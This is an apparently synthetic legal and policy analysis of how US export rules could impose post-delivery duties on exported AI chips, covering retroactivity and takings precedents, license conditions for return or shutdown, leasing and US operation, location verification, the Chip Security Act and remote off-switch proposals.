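### Would a new duty on old chips be retroactive?

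Suppose BIS revises the Abu Dhabi license to require monthly reports from the operators on who uses the 6,000 chips they already have. The operators could object that BIS is changing the terms of a finished transaction.

The main precedent is *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). The federal health department had applied new Medicare payment limits to care that hospitals had already provided, and tried to recover more than $2 million from seven of them. The Supreme Court ruled for the hospitals, holding that a general power to make rules does not normally include the power to make retroactive ones, which Congress must grant expressly. The ECRA provision that grants residual power is broad, but its text doesn't mention retroactive rules.

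In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), an employee had sued over sexual harassment, and while her appeal was pending, Congress allowed victims to recover damages that had not been available before. The Court refused to apply the new law to the earlier harassment. It listed imposing "new duties with respect to transactions already completed" as one sign that a law is retroactive. The operators could argue that BIS is doing this, because it granted the license and they have already bought and received the chips.

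The reply is that BIS would be regulating future use. The Court also said in *Landgraf* that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets people's plans. A ban on gambling, for instance, can apply to someone who had already started building a casino. On this view, a duty to report next month's customers applies to next month's business, regardless of when the operator bought the chips. Section 744.24 works in much the same way when an operator takes on a large Chinese customer after the rule's effective date.

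The reply is probably right for the monthly reports. It would not justify a rule that fined the operators for failing to report last year's customers, or that declared a lawful delivery unlawful after the fact. An order to stop using the chips altogether is a harder case because it would apply only to the future but could destroy most of the value of a past purchase.

In a separate opinion in *Bowen*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a rule with only future effects could still be invalid as "arbitrary" if it unreasonably made past investments worthless. But he based this on the APA's judicial review provisions, which do not apply to BIS's actions under ECRA. A data center owner facing a shutdown therefore could not use this argument, even though it fits the owner's situation best.

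An operator with a good retroactivity argument might still have trouble using it to sue. An ultra vires claim needs a clear prohibition, whereas *Bowen* rests on a presumption about what Congress meant. In *Changji* the court refused to find such a prohibition by applying general principles of interpretation. *Bowen* also concerned a rule for many hospitals, and courts often tolerate retroactive effects more when an agency decides an individual case, such as the terms of one company's license. The argument would probably be more useful as a defense against a fine.

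### Why the government rarely has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A company can claim compensation without arguing that the government acted unlawfully, so it doesn't have to pass the ultra vires test, but it must show that it lost property.

An arms importer failed to show this in *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 1993). Mitchell Arms had permits to import about 9,000 semiautomatic rifles from Yugoslavia. In March 1989 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) stopped processing new applications but told Mitchell that it could rely on its existing permits. Mitchell then confirmed an order, but a week after its first announcement ATF suspended the existing permits too. Customs officers refused to admit the rifles when they arrived.

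Mitchell argued that it had invested in reliance on its permits and that the Constitution protected its expectation of selling the rifles in the United States. It did not claim that the government had taken the rifles or the permits. The court rejected the argument because Mitchell had voluntarily entered a business "subject to pervasive Government control". It also noted that Mitchell still controlled the rifles and could do anything with them except import them in their original form. Mitchell modified and disposed of about half of them.

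Three years later the same court rejected similar claims in *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996). President Clinton had banned arms imports from China in May 1994, and ATF had revoked the importers' permits. The regulations allowed the government to revoke approvals "without notice" on foreign policy grounds, much as § 750.8 does for export licenses. The importers had therefore always risked losing their permits, and the court held that the government did not have to compensate them for the loss.

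ATF told the importers on June 27 that it had revoked their permits as of May 28. This does not clearly support backdating the revocation of an export license, because the embargo itself had made the imports unlawful from May 28. The case also concerned goods that importers still wanted to bring into the country, not goods they had lawfully imported before the ban.

On this reasoning, the exporter in the Abu Dhabi example would almost certainly get no compensation for the lost sale of 4,000 chips, worth about $114 million at the earlier price. It would still own the chips and could sell them elsewhere, though perhaps for less. The operators would have an even weaker claim, because they would still be running the 6,000 chips they had received.

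### Would a shutdown order be different?

An order to switch off or surrender those 6,000 chips would take much more from their owners. The rifle importers needed permits to sell their goods in the United States, but a data center has the right to keep running lawfully delivered chips because it owns them.

The Federal Circuit drew a similar distinction in *Mitchell Arms*. Mitchell had compared itself to United Nuclear, a company that won a takings case after the government stopped it from mining land it had leased. The court replied that United Nuclear's right to mine came with its lease, whereas Mitchell's right to import depended entirely on its permits. A data center owner would argue that its position is closer to United Nuclear's.

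The government would prefer to compare the data center with a plutonium recycling plant owned by Allied-General. The company had spent more than $200 million on the plant with the government's encouragement, but the government then changed its policy on nuclear proliferation and refused the operating permit. The owner received no compensation because the court held that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. That argument would be much stronger for chips used to design weapons than for chips used to run a bank's chatbot. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that the plant never had permission to operate, whereas the chips would already be running lawfully.

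If the United States took the chips for itself, the owner's claim would be stronger still. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government generally has to pay when it physically takes personal property, including raisins from growers in a heavily regulated market. Buyers therefore don't give up their right to be paid for seized chips just because the chips are subject to export controls. The 6,000 chips would be worth about $171 million at the earlier price, before depreciation. But the government does not normally have to compensate an owner for property it lawfully forfeits for an export violation.

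A foreign owner may not be able to bring the claim. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), an Uzbek woman sought compensation for her cafeteria in Tashkent, which she said local authorities had destroyed at the request of the US embassy next door. The Federal Circuit rejected her claim because she had no substantial connection to the United States. A Saudi company could point to its contracts with Nvidia and its dealings with BIS, but it is uncertain whether these would be enough. For most claims of this kind, a foreign citizen's own country must also let Americans sue its government.

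An American cloud company would have a much better claim, because the Fifth Amendment can protect Americans' property abroad. If G42 became a US company before April 2027, it might also have a stronger claim, and a later order to give up its chips could cost the government more.

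## Could a license require chips to be returned or switched off?

A license could probably require chips to be returned or switched off if BIS writes the duty into it before the chips ship and the foreign operator accepts it. Part 750 of the EAR does not limit license conditions to the period before delivery, and an operator that had signed such a term would find it much harder to complain later about retroactivity or lost property. None of the published conditions for AI chips appears to require return or shutdown, though the Gulf licenses are secret and might. Whether an operator could be made to obey depends mostly on who controls the machines and whether they need anything from the United States to keep running.

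### Temporary licenses

US export rules already contain one duty to return exported items. BIS can license a temporary export, such as equipment for a trade show. Under § 750.7(h)(1), a licensee that decides not to bring the items back must apply for permission to dispose of them abroad. If the items will stay abroad permanently, the licensee generally needs the same documents as for a new export to that destination.

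This reverses the usual rule that delivered chips can stay where they are unless someone commits a violation. If BIS licensed 10,000 chips to Abu Dhabi for three years on these terms, it could refuse to let them stay after that without revoking anything. Failing to return them would then violate the license. Under General Prohibition Ten, an operator that knew of the violation could not lawfully keep using the chips.

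But the duty falls on the licensee, usually the exporter, which can't return chips it has sold. A temporary license therefore makes sense only if the exporter still owns the chips or has a contractual right to take them back. Section 750.7(h)(1) also gives BIS no right to recall the chips early. Revoking the license in the first year might put the return duty in doubt, for the same reason it puts other license terms in doubt. BIS does not appear to have used a temporary license for a commercial AI data center.

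### The nuclear right of return

The United States has a stronger right over its nuclear exports. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it needs a cooperation agreement with a country before it can send reactors or reactor fuel there. Since 1978, Congress has required new agreements with countries not recognized as nuclear-weapon states to include a right of return. If the country detonates a nuclear explosive or ends its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States can demand back the material and equipment it supplied, along with any plutonium or other special nuclear material produced with them.

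The 2009 agreement with the UAE goes further. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and the United States may end cooperation and demand its exports back if the UAE breaks that promise. As is usual in these agreements, the country that demands the return must pay fair market value for what it removes.

The United States does not appear to have ever used its right to demand the return of nuclear exports. India tested nuclear weapons in 1974, before Congress required a clause granting that right, and again in 1998, after its agreement with the United States had expired. Other countries have returned a good deal of American-supplied reactor fuel, but under voluntary programs.

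The most useful feature of the nuclear model for AI chips is that the host government itself owes the duty. A Saudi company that had promised to return its chips could say that Saudi law forbade it, but the Saudi government could not easily say the same about its own promise. Under § 750.4(b)(3), BIS can already ask the State Department to get assurances about end use from a foreign government when it would otherwise reject a license application. That procedure might also cover a promise not to obstruct a shutdown.

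The US may be unable to enforce even a government's promise to return equipment. If the UAE refused to return a reactor component, the US could stop supplying the country and put pressure on it, but could hardly send a team to collect the part. Cutting off supplies would also take longer to affect a data center, which can run for years on the chips it already has, than a reactor, which needs new fuel every year or two.

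### What the data center program required

The program for vetted data centers began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule divided it into "universal" approvals, for companies building in many countries, and "national" approvals, for companies building in a particular country.

Applicants needed a good record, or at least a credible plan, on physical, cyber and personnel security, compliance with US export law, and respect for human rights, according to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that approved companies would also have had baseline security duties from January 15, 2026. These duties would have continued after the chips arrived. They do not appear to have required companies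 to return chips or switch them off, so BIS's main remedy would have been to withdraw the approval and stop further deliveries.

The universal and national approvals probably ended on November 19, 2026, when BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes" the rule had made. It is less clear whether the rescission restored the original 2024 program, which predated the AI Diffusion Rule, or left nothing in place. BIS amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the program, but did not mention data center approvals in its summary of the November rule. This may matter little in practice, because BIS does not appear to have announced an approval for any data center.

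### The January 2026 terms for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published more detailed terms for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS previously presumed it would deny licenses to send these chips to China or Macau. It now considers each application individually if the exporter meets certain requirements, most of which concern the sale itself.

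| Requirement | Does it continue after delivery? |
|---|---|
| Exports must not delay orders from US customers | No |
| Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to US customers | No, though it limits later shipments |
| An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment | No |
| The applicant must list remote users with links to China and seven other countries | Probably only as a duty to report material changes |
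| The recipient must screen its customers | Yes |
| The recipient must secure the site and limit cloud access | Yes |

A breach of the continuing duties or a false list of remote users could trigger General Prohibition Ten. But these license terms would not help the US government if the data center had complied with all of them and the government wanted the chips switched off because of a crisis over Taiwan.

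The testing requirement may also have made it easier for BIS to cut off servicing. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. A denial order's standard ban on servicing would therefore cover H200s sold under the new policy, though it may miss chips shipped directly from Taiwan to the customer.

### A signed duty to return or power down

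The simplest design is a license condition that takes effect when BIS sends a notice. The operator might agree to switch the chips off within 30 days and, within six months, return them or sell them to a BIS-approved buyer. The exporter would pass the condition on to the operator and get its signature.

On paper, such a condition would have considerable force. An operator that ignored the notice would violate the license and could be fined, and General Prohibition Ten could apply to both the operator and its suppliers. BIS already sets conditions on how recipients use goods, and the operator would have agreed to this one to get the chips. Both facts would weaken any argument that BIS has no authority to regulate whether a machine is on.

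The condition should state that it survives the license's revocation or expiry, since the EAR do not settle either point. The parties should also repeat it in a separate agreement, in case BIS later drops the license requirement and the condition ends, as G42's probably did.

Enforcement is the main weakness. A state-backed company with no American assets could ignore the notice and probably never pay a fine. It could also shut the chips down and easily switch them back on later, although faking a shutdown would be harder. At two kilowatts each, 10,000 running GB300s draw about 20 megawatts, and inspectors could see that in the site's electricity records if the host government gave them access.

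Returning the chips would be harder to reverse than switching them off, but the operator would give up hardware that cost about $286 million. Washington could reduce the operator's incentive to refuse by agreeing in advance on a price for the chips, as it does in nuclear agreements. If the chips lost a fifth of their original value each year, buying them back after two years would cost about $172 million.

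The wording of the trigger would affect the price of the deal, because banks would charge more to lend against chips that Washington could recall whenever it liked. They would worry less if BIS could act only after a stated event, such as an unauthorized sale or the host government seizing the data center. But a narrow list of events would leave Washington with no right to act in a crisis it hadn't foreseen.

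### American ownership with a lease

Instead of selling the chips, an American company could lease them to the foreign operator. BIS could require the American owner to end the lease on notice, and the owner's US assets and executives would be within reach of US courts. A temporary license would fit this arrangement well, because the licensee would have the right to bring the chips home.

When the US leases military equipment to a foreign government, the Arms Export Control Act already requires the lease to let the president end it at any time and demand the equipment's immediate return.

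However, an owner may be unable to recover a machine from another country, as aircraft lessors found after Russia invaded Ukraine. Foreign lessors owned hundreds of the planes that Russian airlines were flying. Sanctions required many lessors to end their leases, but Russia let its airlines keep the planes. AerCap, the largest lessor, took a charge of about $2.7 billion in the first quarter of 2022, mostly for aircraft it could not recover. Lessors repossessed some planes that were outside Russia at the time, but a data center's servers stay in the country.

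Leasing would probably work best in countries whose courts would help an American owner recover its property, which are also the countries where it is least needed. Elsewhere it would still simplify the legal position, because the foreign operator could not claim that Washington had taken its chips, and the American owner would have accepted the risk when it applied for the license. The owner would presumably charge more to cover that risk, and Gulf buyers that want computing power under their own control might refuse to lease.

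### American operation

The United States would have more practical control if an American company also ran the machines. Its engineers could hold the administrator accounts and the keys that decrypt stored data, and a license condition could require them to cut off access when BIS gave notice. They could do that from the United States in minutes.

Members of Congress have considered treating operation by a US company as a safeguard. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic certifications from a US-headquartered company that it had accounted for all its chips and kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of them. The draft was meant to prevent smuggling, but a company with that much control could usually also switch the chips off.

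A case in India shows how quickly this can work and how a local court can get involved. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, a refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A Gulf court could order an American operator to keep a data center running, and the operator's local staff might be punished if they disobeyed.

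Credentials also protect data and software better than they protect the chips. People in the building could wipe the servers and install new software. They would lose the AI models and customer data stored there but might keep most of the computing power. To prevent this, the servers would need a check that rejects any software the American operator has not signed and that the host cannot remove.

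Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, comes closest to this design. Neither company needs a license for chips it uses in the UAE, so BIS would need another way to require a shutdown, perhaps through the companies' entries on its list of approved entities.

### Location verification

The fourth design builds the control into the chip or its software. Location verification is the mildest version. In a "ping-based" system, a trusted server at a known site sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The time this takes shows the maximum distance the chip can be from the server.

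Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Abu Dhabi gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, could not answer over fiber in less than 60 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, since a computer in Abu Dhabi could then answer in place of a chip in China.

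This would help BIS find smuggled chips. It would add very little after a revocation, when BIS usually knows where the chips are and wants them to stop running. It also doesn't reveal who is using a chip remotely from another country.

Nvidia will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The company announced the requirement on November 30, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress, according to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026). A supplier can impose such checks through its contracts even if BIS has not required them.

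### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind compulsory, but it had not become law as of December 5, 2026. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*).

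By July, the act's supporters expected it to go into the Senate's annual defense bill with two other chip bills (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last one supporters needed before adding the measures to the defense bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

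The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but it would not have to be able to turn the chip off. It would not have to be electronic either, because Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead. A stricter version from August 2025 specifically required location verification (House Rules Committee, 2025).

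The act would do little about chips already installed, because using them normally is not an export or a transfer. If the owner sold them after the requirement took effect, the chips would need the mechanism it calls for. Inspections might be the only practical option for older chips.

Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrived, and that visits should be random or at short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is a good one. It matters more for a few boxes of chips than for a working cluster, which nobody could move overnight unnoticed.

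The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that without it BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers toward Chinese chips and generous exports that smugglers can exploit. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

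That objection has since become harder to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to reporters' questions about his account. But in December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in.

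### Should chips have an off switch?

Chips could be disabled remotely in two ways. The manufacturer could send a chip a command to stop, but an operator could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Alternatively, the chip could stop by itself unless it received a new signed permission every few months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the second kind.

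Under the second system, revoking a license would affect chips already installed, which it otherwise does not. Each permission would be a renewal key, and the supplier probably could not lawfully send one after BIS revoked the license. If permissions lasted 90 days and their expiry dates were spread evenly over that period, half the chips would stop within 45 days and the rest by day 90. BIS would not need cooperation from the operator or the host government. For chips that shipped without a license, BIS would first have to impose a license requirement on the renewals.

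Nvidia strongly opposes remote disabling. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in off switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He compared the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to give the US government access to private communications. Researchers found a serious flaw in the Clipper Chip, and the government eventually abandoned it.

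The security objection is strongest against a stop command, because anyone who stole the signing key could shut down data centers around the world. Someone who stole the key to a renewal system could keep smuggled chips running but could not directly stop anyone else's. But under a renewal system, if the manufacturer's servers failed for long enough, or a hacker kept them offline, lawful customers' chips would stop working too. Longer permissions would reduce that risk but also make a revocation slower to take effect.

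Nvidia's commercial objection, that an off switch would drive away foreign buyers, is harder to answer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. Suspicion alone was enough to prompt that summons, so a real off switch would give foreign governments a good reason to buy from someone else. Customers such as a hospital network in Riyadh would also have to accept that a dispute between two governments could shut down their computers.

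A government with skilled engineers and years of physical access to the chips might be able to defeat even a well-designed off switch. The switch would also come too late for most chips already abroad. A supplier might add some controls through a software update, but an operator that expected trouble with the US government could decline to install it.
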